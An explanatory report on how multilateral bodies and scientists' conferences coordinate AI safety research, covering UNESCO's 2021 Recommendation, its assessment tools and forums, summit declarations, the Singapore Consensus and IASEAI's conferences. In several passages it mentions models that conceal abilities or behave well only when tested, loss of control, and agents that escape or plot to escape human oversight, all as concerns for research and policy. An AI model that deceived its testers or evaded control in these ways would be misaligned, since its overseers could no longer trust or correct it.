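# UNESCO and international AI safety conferences: how multilateral bodies coordinate safety research

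## What multilateral bodies are and why safety research needs coordination

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people misuse them, and how developers and governments can prevent the resulting harm. Companies and universities in a few countries do most of it. Since 2021, governments, UN agencies and associations of scientists have also been meeting to agree on which problems researchers should study first, how to test AI systems, and which norms developers should follow. AI has also become a routine subject for heads of government. During the high-level week of the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

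Many of the organisers are multilateral bodies, meaning organisations or standing processes in which several states take part under agreed rules. A convening is a meeting held to produce a shared text, finding or commitment. Multilateral bodies, single governments and groups of scientists can all hold convenings, and the weight of the resulting text depends a good deal on who held the meeting.

### Who convenes, and with what authority

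UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is a UN agency with 194 member states and its headquarters in Paris. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), whose first version dates from 1945, its purpose is to contribute to peace by promoting collaboration through education, science and culture. It may not intervene in matters that fall essentially within a member's domestic jurisdiction, but it can set norms through its General Conference, the assembly of all members, which meets every two years and gives each state one vote. The conference can adopt a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, by a two-thirds majority, or a non-binding recommendation by a simple majority. In both cases, every member must submit the text to its competent authorities within a year and later report on what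 it did. The constitution sets no penalty for a member whose authorities consider the text but take no action.

In 2021, UNESCO's members chose the weaker form, a recommendation, for AI. Members can also leave, and a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after they give notice. *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (UN News, 2025) reported that the United States gave notice in July 2025, so the home country of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will be outside the organisation from the end of December 2026.

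The UN General Assembly has a much wider remit but not much more legal force. Each of its 193 member states has one vote, and most resolutions pass by consensus after informal negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. Its decisions do not legally bind governments, though UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, says they carry "the weight of world opinion". The Assembly can, however, create new bodies. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that in August 2025 it set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to receive the panel's annual reports.

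The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a smaller body, made up mostly of wealthy economies, and its strengths are common standards and data. It issued principles on AI in 2019, two years before UNESCO's text, and 50 countries have adopted them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), a record of a session in New Delhi. The OECD also keeps a catalogue of open-source safety tools and works on incident reporting, which means telling an authority or other developers about an AI system's serious failure or near miss.

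A summit of invited leaders has no charter and no fixed membership. The host picks the guests, and a text commits only those who sign it. This makes a summit quick and lets companies sign alongside states. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November 2026. But the most important parties can be absent, and neither the United States nor China signed in Paris. A summit's text is also not a UN decision, even when the UN co-hosts. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that a summit hosted by Barbados and the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, a text that came from the summit and not from a vote of the General Assembly.

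Scientists' associations operate outside the intergovernmental system. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has several thousand members and close to 200 affiliated organisations, its director, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the session that Digital Watch recorded. Such an association can call conferences, publish statements and choose its subjects without a foreign ministry's approval, but it cannot commit a government's money, speak for a state, or oblige a company to open a model for inspection. Some meetings involve both governments and researchers. The government of Singapore organised the two conferences behind the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, while researchers led the drafting.

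### Why safety research may fall short

Much of this safety research concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Researchers study them largely through evaluations, which test what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. One outcome they want to prevent is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

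The usual argument for diplomacy on AI safety comes from the economics of public goods. It is meant to explain why coordination is needed even though companies have their own reasons to sell safe products and rich states can pay for research. One party can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its provider cannot keep anyone from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as international examples. Ocean fish stocks do not qualify, since one fleet's catch leaves less for the next, and neither do satellite networks, because the operator can lock people out.

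Knowledge about AI safety comes fairly close to being a public good. If a team in London uses a method for detecting that a model is hiding its abilities, the method works just as well for a team in Seoul, and once its developers publish it, they cannot limit who uses it. But whoever develops the method bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so everyone else has a reason to wait. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect total investment to fall below the level that would be best for all. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which sketched an international "Safety Project" with pooled researchers, computing power and access to models, had already warned that AI safety "may be underfunded by default".

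As an illustration, suppose a test method costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five countries. No country will develop it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 4. If all five split the cost evenly, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. But a country that stays out while the other four proceed gains 4 without paying, and the four then pay 2.5 each. If a second country leaves, the remaining three pay about 3.3 each, which is still just worth it. If a third leaves, the last two would have to pay 5 each for something worth 4, so the project ends. An agreement on who pays what is one way to prevent this, provided the parties keep to it.

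The argument has weaknesses, which Blomquist and colleagues themselves raise. One is that some states may form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. If the method in the example were worth 12 to a country with a large AI industry, that country would pay the full 10 by itself, and the other four would benefit without taking part. The case for coordination would then have to rest on something other than money, such as who decides which risks and languages the tests cover. Great powers acting separately could also spur each other into a race.

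Safety and capability research are also hard to separate. Some safety work makes models more powerful, and some requires powerful models. Suppose that publishing the test method also makes dangerous abilities easier to copy, which reduces the method's net value to each country by 3, from 4 to 1. The total value is then 5, so a joint project costing 10 is no longer worth doing. The computing power, money and skilled people needed for research are also not public goods, since a researcher working in one laboratory is unavailable to others. The Singapore Consensus is based on the more hopeful view that even rivals can share certain kinds of safety research without losing much competitive advantage. The net value of sharing will vary by project. The public-good argument gives a reason to expect too little safety research, but it doesn't measure the size of the shortfall.

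Duplicated work is a separate problem that arises when countries want the method badly enough to pay for it themselves. If it is worth 12 to each of the five and none of them shares, they will spend 50 in total on five versions of something that one team could have built for 10. The cause is a lack of information about what others are doing. Some repetition is useful, because a second team that reaches the same result by its own route gives everyone more reason to believe the first. But the check isn't worth much unless the second team knows of the first result.

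Even if everyone pays for research and publishes it, the results may be impossible to compare. Suppose one institute gives a model a single attempt at each of a set of hacking tasks and reports a success rate of 20 per cent. Another institute tests a different model on the same tasks, allows ten attempts with software tools, and reports 60 per cent. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the second model is more dangerous or scored higher only because it had more attempts and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) warns that outcomes can depend substantially on the set-up. It calls for testers to record the version of the system, the environment, the criteria for success and the elicitation procedure, which is how they tried to draw out the ability.

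This last problem resembles choosing which side of the road to drive on. Everyone gains from a common rule but disagrees over whose rule it should be, and free-riding plays little part. In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called protections against AI risks fragmented, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026, in Chinese) reports that he also asked states for comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious accidents.

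### What the meetings produce

The texts these meetings produce differ in whom they address and what the addressee would have to do, though they look alike and press coverage often treats them as interchangeable.

A soft-law norm is a text that states agree to but no court or regulator can enforce. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the main example. Governments are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation if necessary, and to involve businesses and research bodies.

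A research agenda is a published, prioritized list of research problems for funders and researchers. The first Singapore meeting produced one, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Bengio and colleagues describe the text as "not a policy document" in the second edition. They call for, among other things, harder tests of what models can do in cyber attacks and evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Endorsing such a list does not oblige a government to change anything, unless it also funds research.

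A scientific assessment summarizes research without telling governments what to do, so it requires little of ministers beyond reading it. More than 90 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which was meant to give leaders a common point of reference. Assessments are not sharply separate from research agendas, since many of the same people write both, and the *Singapore Consensus* presents its list of research priorities as a complement to the report.

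Shared test methods are the most technical of the outputs. They require AI safety institutes to run the same evaluation in the same way and disclose how they did it, and may also require developers to provide access to their models. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks, though some now have other names.

A political declaration is a statement of intent by leaders, sometimes joined by companies. The signatories in Paris agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and the developers among them promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. Two leaders can be enough to start a declaration. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* mentions one such case, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued by Finland's president and Norway's prime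 minister. Like a UNESCO recommendation, a declaration is not legally binding. But UNESCO's members adopt a norm under standing rules and must report on it afterwards, whereas leaders can sign a declaration and take no further action.

None of this is binding law. It also differs from a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

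### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

UNESCO frames its work on AI in terms of ethics, which it defines broadly. Its 2021 Recommendation treats AI ethics as a "systematic normative reflection" on how societies should deal with AI's effects on people, societies and the environment, and as a basis on which they may accept or reject the technology. Safety and security are one of its ten principles, alongside others such as fairness, privacy and sustainability. The Recommendation describes safety risks as "unwanted harms".

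The Singapore Consensus is about safety and has a narrower scope than UNESCO's text. It covers only technical research that makes general-purpose AI more trustworthy, and excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It therefore leaves out a purpose-built program that sorts job applications and marks down women, which is a central case for UNESCO. One of its own central cases is a general-purpose model that conceals its abilities from testers, which UNESCO's text covers only through general language about harm and oversight.

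*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, objects that the technical reading of safety gets in the way of meaningful debate and policy, and argues for a discipline of system safety in the public interest. The scope of "safety" has widened a little since then. The 2026 Singapore text includes child safety, mental health and society's ability to absorb failures, all of which would also fit in a document on ethics. The two vocabularies still attract different people, so it helps to check which of the two a declaration's drafters had in mind when they wrote "safety".

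### The cases by date

| Date | Convener | Participants | Output or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO General Conference, Paris | UNESCO member states | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence |
| December 2022, February 2024, June 2025 | UNESCO with host governments in Prague, Kranj and Bangkok | Governments, researchers, companies | Global Forums on the Ethics of AI |
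| November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom, Seoul | Governments and AI companies | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| November 2024 | United States, San Francisco | AI safety institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the EU | First meeting of their international network; first joint test |
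| January 2025 | United Kingdom; Yoshua Bengio as chair | More than 90 experts | First full International AI Safety Report |
| February 2025 | France and India, Paris | Governments, companies, researchers | AI Action Summit statement |
| April 2025 | Singapore | AI scientists from several countries | First Singapore Consensus |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly, New York | 193 member states | Resolution 79/325: scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
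| February 2026 | Yoshua Bengio as chair | Experts, with the backing of 29 national governments | Second International AI Safety Report |
| February 2026 | India, New Delhi | Governments, companies, researchers | AI summit and leaders' declaration |
| February 2026 | IASEAI, at UNESCO House, Paris | More than 1,300 registrants | Second annual IASEAI conference |
| 18–19 May 2026 | Singapore | More than 100 participants from 13 countries | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
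| 9 November 2026 | Leaders' meeting, Paris | Nine governments and nine companies as signatories | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security |
| 23 November 2026 | Barbados and the United Nations, Bridgetown | More than 250 representatives | Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity |

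## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and its global forums

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference passed a resolution asking the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics and present it in two years. Members had therefore decided against a binding text before drafting began.

### Drafting, 2019 to 2021

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They wrote a first version in six weeks, working online because of the pandemic, and revised it after a public consultation that summer. The consultation drew more than 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Governments received the draft in September, and 48 member states sent comments.

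UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) is the official account of the negotiations that followed. About 300 participants, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, took part in two online sessions. The first, in April 2021, covered only a small part of the text. Before the second, in June, delegates held more than 40 hours of informal consultations over 12 days and worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They finished largely because many of them withdrew amendments that nobody else supported.

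Delegates could agree on fairly firm wording for the Recommendation because it did not bind them. Russia proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought them unnecessary, since a recommendation is voluntary anyway, but accepted them. Delegates later declined to weaken the paragraph on the role of businesses much, partly because the voluntary clause was already in place. Russia and Iran also wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, but a large majority refused, arguing that the text was non-binding.

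The General Conference adopted the Recommendation unanimously on 23 November 2021. As with any UNESCO recommendation, member states' main duty is to report on what they have done, and each decides whether to change its laws. When journalists asked that month what would become of a non-binding text, UNESCO officials replied that member states realised the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). The officials were describing members' goodwill, which may be all that a recommendation can rely on.

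### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs. It begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The passage on interconnected societies draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person because of other people. Ten principles turn the values into requirements for AI systems: proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, sustainability, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public literacy, and governance in which everyone affected can take part. The Recommendation then sets out actions for governments in eleven policy areas, including data, health, gender, culture and labour.

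Human dignity is one example of how the Recommendation's values, principles and policy areas connect. Under the value, no human being should be harmed or subordinated at any stage of an AI system's life cycle. Under the principle of human oversight, an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. Under the policy area on governance, states should not give AI systems legal personality when writing liability rules, so that a person or company always answers for the damage. UNESCO recorded that Japan accepted this but asked the rapporteur to note that the discussion should stay open because there was no international consensus.

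The principles can also conflict. If a developer discloses how a model works, outsiders can check it more easily, but attackers may also learn from the disclosure. The Recommendation does not rank the principles, and leaves such cases to a "contextual assessment" that respects proportionality and human rights. Two governments could therefore make opposite decisions about the same disclosure and both cite the Recommendation.

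### The clauses closest to safety

Safety and security share one short paragraph among the Recommendation's principles. It states that safety risks and vulnerabilities to attack should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated" throughout a system's life, but not who should do this. The only method it proposes is better access to data, so that developers can train and validate models on good-quality data while protecting privacy. This would help with a medical program that fails on patients missing from its training data. It would help much less with a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because good data does not reveal how the model would behave unobserved.

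In paragraph 64, under the policy area on governance, the UNESCO Recommendation calls on governments and multilateral organisations to take a leading role in AI safety and develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". It also says that states and companies should "continuously support strategic research on potential safety and security risks". This is the nearest the Recommendation comes to a research agenda, but it doesn't list research problems, rank them or specify an amount of funding. The explicit request for additional funding is for research on transparency, explainability, inclusion and literacy.

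Another clause anticipates the evaluations that AI safety institutes now run. It calls on developers and other actors to conduct broad tests of any system identified as a potential risk to human rights before it reaches the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. Testing a frontier model before release would meet this request. However, the clause applies only once someone has identified the model as such a risk, and a ministry might not do so on the basis of the model's general ability to write attack code.

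Under the Recommendation, states should ensure that they can always trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. People may cede control "in limited contexts", but the decision to do so remains theirs, and as a rule they should not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. These rules concern who answers for a decision, and they presuppose that whoever hands over control can take it back, which is not the case in a loss of control. A company could satisfy the rule on responsibility by naming a responsible manager for every system it runs, even if the manager had no working means of stopping one of them.

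The members were most direct about two uses, stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people by their behaviour and granting or refusing them benefits accordingly, but the Recommendation defines neither term. Given the voluntary clause, the sentence is closer to a shared condemnation than a ban, though commentators sometimes call it one. A government that describes its camera network as crime prevention can also deny that the sentence applies.

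The clauses on research are scattered and cover many topics. States should invest in AI research, "notably AI ethics research", train researchers in research ethics, and bring in disciplines such as law, psychology and philosophy. They should encourage companies to open their data to scientists, especially in poorer countries. In the policy area on health, they should support research into depression, anxiety, isolation and addiction linked to AI, and into how years of interaction with AI systems affect children. The General Conference adopted these clauses a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

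UNESCO members already disagreed about access to models in 2021. The Recommendation says that where human rights face a serious threat, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". According to UNESCO, Singapore objected that the clause did not specify who would receive them, and that such a general requirement could damage privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The other members kept the clause without specifying the recipients.

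### What a 2021 text leaves out

The Recommendation has no provisions specific to frontier models and none on loss of control. It also lacks capability thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities, and a system for reporting incidents to other countries. It mentions malicious use and dual use only in passing. Its only discussion of the distant future concerns what AI might do to "humans' special sense of experience and agency", which refers to how people see themselves rather than their ability to switch a system off.

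Timing explains part of this. The experts finished their first version in May 2020, just as OpenAI was presenting GPT-3, the language model from which it later developed ChatGPT. Most governments then knew AI as software that sorted applications, recognised faces or recommended videos, and a text about bias, privacy and surveillance fits such systems well. But timing cannot explain all of it, because researchers had been writing for years before 2021 about machines that resist correction.

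UNESCO's mandate also narrowed the Recommendation, which covers AI only where it falls within education, science, culture and the agency's other fields. A few delegations asked for more references to peace, security and stability, but the majority said the draft dealt with these sufficiently. The drafters wanted the text to last, so they gave no single definition of AI, since any definition would have to change with the technology. Delegates cut long lists for a similar reason. The text instead describes AI as systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". This covers both frontier models and spam filters, but the Recommendation gives regulators little help in deciding how differently to treat them.

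### The two assessment tools

Member states asked UNESCO for two tools to help them apply the Recommendation. UNESCO says it launched both on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Prague. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines one AI system in its intended setting, but neither measures a model's capabilities.

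Russia had opposed both tools during the negotiations. Its delegates wanted UNESCO to provide them only "upon request" and argued that evaluation was not the organisation's business. Other members replied that developing methods was part of UNESCO's work and that the draft already limited the help to "interested Member States". The tools remained, but no state has to use them, so a government that expects an embarrassing result can decline.

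UNESCO's staff designed the readiness assessment with outside experts. They turned the themes of the Recommendation into concrete indicators and drew up a work plan that divides tasks between UNESCO and the country, as UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains. The questions cover a country's legal, social, cultural, scientific, educational and technical capacities. Assessors look at whether existing laws are adequate for AI and whether civil servants have the necessary skills, according to IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. UNESCO set up an online observatory to publish the results so that governments can learn from one another.

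Chile was the first country to complete the assessment and publish its report. UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, Foresight, which worked directly with a government ministry and completed four phases in under a year, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. In May 2024 the government published an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI by level of risk. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. The timing suggests some influence, but Chile had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, before the assessment tool existed, and the bill's risk categories resemble those of the European Union's AI Act. The assessment probably helped the government continue work it had already begun.

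Published counts of countries using UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology include both those that have finished and those that have barely begun. About 50 countries, 14 of them in Latin America, were using it when indicelatam.cl described Chile's experience. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, put the number that UNESCO had worked with at nearly 60. Fewer have a finished report. Bangladesh's came out in November 2025, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Kazakhstan only launched its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

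The readiness assessments' findings concern national institutions. Cambodia's assessors noted work on data protection, cybersecurity and ethics guidelines, but also some fragmentation and the lack of a finalised national AI strategy, according to OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). El Salvador's assessment, which UNESCO produced with the country's own AI agency, found it to be a regional leader on readiness indicators, with strong data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. India's technology ministry also launched its country's report jointly with UNESCO, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Such cooperation gives assessors access to officials and documents, but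 it also gives the government under assessment a say in the findings, so praise deserves more caution than criticism.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) does similar work. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports that UNDP completed 26 national AI assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had 10 more under way. UNESCO's and UNDP's assessments may cover different questions, and UNDP says it acts on requests from governments. Still, a small ministry that answers two sets of UN assessors has less time to act on either set of findings.

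The Ethical Impact Assessment applies to a single purchase or project. Suppose a city wants a program that ranks applications for housing benefit. Under the UNESCO Recommendation, officials would first ask whether they need AI and, if so, which method is appropriate. If the program would violate human rights, they should not use it. Otherwise they identify who might suffer from its mistakes, especially marginalised groups, women and workers, and consider its environmental effects. They then plan how to prevent the harm, test the program, invite outside reviewers and residents to comment, and publish the assessment where appropriate. They continue to monitor the program once it is running.

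This procedure makes sense for a program with one purpose and a known group of applicants. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot list everyone who will use the model or what they will use it for. The city could assess its own use of such a model, but it would have to rely on the developer's account of much of how the model works internally.

UNESCO has also begun to apply the Recommendation to companies through its AI Company Data Initiative. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* says that 31 per cent of the companies the initiative studied claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12 per cent offered structured, comprehensive training. The gap is a reason to be cautious about relying on companies' claims, but these figures cover staff training and do not measure how safely the companies' models behave.

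### The Global Forums, from Prague to Riyadh

UNESCO's Global Forum brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss how to apply the Recommendation. After Prague, it met in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024 and in Bangkok in June 2025. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority organised the fourth meeting in partnership with UNESCO, in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September 2026. It had 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers in over 30 sessions, according to Xinhua's Arabic service.

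Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, telling the opening ceremony that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace." The forum's declared aim was to turn principles into practice. Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of ITU, discussed safety in terms that would have been unusual in 2021, saying that the forum was meeting amid growing concern about AI safety and the oversight of AI's increasing capabilities. He also raised data centres' use of energy and water and the future of jobs. The Saudi authority's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said that his country had issued AI ethics principles in line with the Recommendation in 2022 and a national framework for managing AI risks in 2026. This is some evidence that the Recommendation has had influence, but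 it comes from the host and shows only that the documents exist, not what effects they have had.

Alghamdi also argued that countries should share common principles while fitting their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. Delegates had fought over this balance in 2021. According to UNESCO, Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, and Russia also wanted to delete one to local customs and religious traditions. The final text kept both references, requiring that customs be considered but that human rights come first. How a government interprets this wording matters a great deal for clauses such as the one on mass surveillance.

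The forum's main product was a joint declaration. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), about 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum, and the declaration came out of a closed ministerial session. The participants asked for closer international cooperation, more UNESCO help with national strategies, and special attention to developing countries, notably in Africa, which have less access to AI capacity and infrastructure. They described the 2021 Recommendation as the common framework to keep building on. As allAfrica describes it, the declaration contains no research priorities, test methods or commitments from developers.

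Ministers adopted it on 15 September, the day the forum opened, so the expert sessions over the next two days cannot have shaped it. At a meeting meant to set research priorities, researchers would need to debate first and ministers respond afterwards. Scientists who wanted to discuss technical safety had met at UNESCO in February 2026, at a conference that IASEAI ran.

### Too general to guide safety work?

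The Recommendation does not help researchers choose between problems such as detecting deception in models and securing models against theft. UNESCO's member states agreed that measurable safety standards should be developed, but they did not state what to measure.

At a UNESCO panel in New Delhi in February 2026, the moderator, a senior UNESCO official, said that getting from principles to practice was often "very challenging", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026). Her colleague Tawfik Jelassi, an assistant director-general, answered that designers should build ethical reflection into a system from the start. He thought that innovation was compatible with ethics but conflicted with regulation, because creative people should not be restricted. The moderator had just said that she knew of no study showing that regulation had held back the pharmaceutical industry.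 Their disagreement is relevant to how a state should apply the Recommendation, which repeatedly calls for regulatory frameworks.

The strongest argument for UNESCO's approach is its reach. The Singapore meeting of May 2026 had participants from 13 countries, and nine governments signed the Paris Declaration that November. UNESCO has worked inside several times as many administrations, including some that play no part in testing frontier models and are unlikely to do so soon. For a country without a finished AI strategy, a review of its laws and institutions is more immediately useful than a ranked list of problems in machine deception. A text specific enough to guide a laboratory in 2021 would also have become outdated quickly.

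UNDP's assessments serve similar states, and every UN member can take part in the General Assembly's new Global Dialogue, so the stronger claim, that only UNESCO reaches some states, goes too far. UNESCO's reach also does not resolve the researchers' objection. A ministry that completes a readiness assessment may learn that it needs a data protection law, but it would still need test results and advice from elsewhere to judge a developer's claim that a new model is safe.

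### The United States' withdrawal

The United States followed the 2021 negotiations as a non-member observer and rejoined UNESCO only in 2023, after both tools had launched. ITU writes that the Recommendation "commits all 194 Member States" to its principles. "Commits" is too strong for a voluntary text, and the 194 include the United States, which had no vote when the others adopted it.

As of early December 2026, the United States still has a seat and a vote in the General Conference, but it will lose both when its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the month, unless it reverses the decision. After that, UNESCO can no longer expect even a report from the government with jurisdiction over the leading American developers. UNESCO would also lose American contributions, which by its own account made up about 8 per cent of its total budget in 2025. It would have to replace the money or cut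 programmes, possibly including country assessments.

Private American organisations can stay involved with UNESCO. Salesforce belongs to UNESCO's Business Council, and its chief ethics officer spoke at the New Delhi panel, according to Digital Watch. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported India's readiness assessment, as CADE reported. Most of the readiness programme can also continue without the US government, because it is aimed mainly at countries that are still building their institutions. Losing the US as a member would matter more if UNESCO wanted to set standards for frontier models, because the US government is best placed to make American developers cooperate, although US membership never gave UNESCO a right to inspect a company's models.

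## Conferences run by scientists, including IASEAI at UNESCO House

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is not part of either of the two intergovernmental bodies that have lent it their buildings. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* gives 2025 as the association's founding year. Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes it as an independent nonprofit that connects experts from universities, policy groups, civil society and industry. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was its president at the first conference.

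### The first conference, at the OECD

IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, a few days before the leaders' AI Action Summit in the same city. Admission was free but by invitation. According to Civic Tech Field Guide, people applied with a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. The speakers listed by the OECD included its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, and the Nobel laureates Maria Ressa, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton.

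The programme covered social, political and environmental questions as well as the control of AI. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, by Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington, includes notes on several talks. Stiglitz, an economist, argued that the main problems with AI are social and political, because companies' interests differ from society's. Kate Crawford wanted regulators to make companies fully disclose their energy sources and emissions. The physicist Max Tegmark spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He said that medicine and other useful applications do not need AGI, that nobody knows how to control it, and that China and the United States would each serve their own interests by preventing it.

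Evi Micha presented technical results on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, in a talk that Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* summarises. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, an answer with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). An answer that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 about 73 per cent of the time. When people disagree, fitting a single set of scores to their choices amounts to holding a vote. Micha showed that this vote fails basic principles of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide, so a developer could collect honest opinions from a representative group and still train a model that reflects them badly. Micha also proposed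 other rules.

On the second day, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the association based it on the research and discussions at the conference. The statement came after researchers had spoken, whereas ministers at UNESCO's forum in Riyadh adopted their declaration on the opening day. Still, two days with more than 40 talks left little time for drafting, so the organisers had probably prepared much of the list beforehand. One point calls for more publicly funded research. Another is about preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society, which is mostly a matter for regulation and other public action. The call also asks people to recognise how significant recent developments in AI are.

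It had little visible effect on the leaders who met the following week. Fifty-eight countries signed the leaders' statement, which did not mention the International AI Safety Report and, according to Knott, contained nothing concrete about AI risks. Knott found the side events interesting and asked how their content could get into the agreements that leaders sign. Access to the summit was evidently not enough to achieve this, since he lists Russell, Hinton, Stiglitz and Ressa among those who were there.

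A participant from an American advocacy group complained, in Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), that the conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". The author shared that commitment but wanted the debate to include people who fear that regulation will cost growth or help rival countries. Knott found more opponents of regulation at a separate conference on AI, science and society in Paris that week, where Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so leading researchers disagree, and a call to action from one side does not represent the whole profession.

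### The second conference, at UNESCO House

The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, the agency's headquarters in Paris. More than 1,300 people registered, while Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* put attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The figures can both be right, since some registrants may not have attended and some attendees may not have been researchers.

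Russell warned policymakers on the first day. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that he asked the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", a world that was developing AGI, put tests in place, and then saw its systems fail the tests and behave dangerously. He was describing the present, and his concerns included AI agents that escape human control or plot to do so. Testing alone does not solve this problem, because someone must also decide in advance what happens when a system fails.

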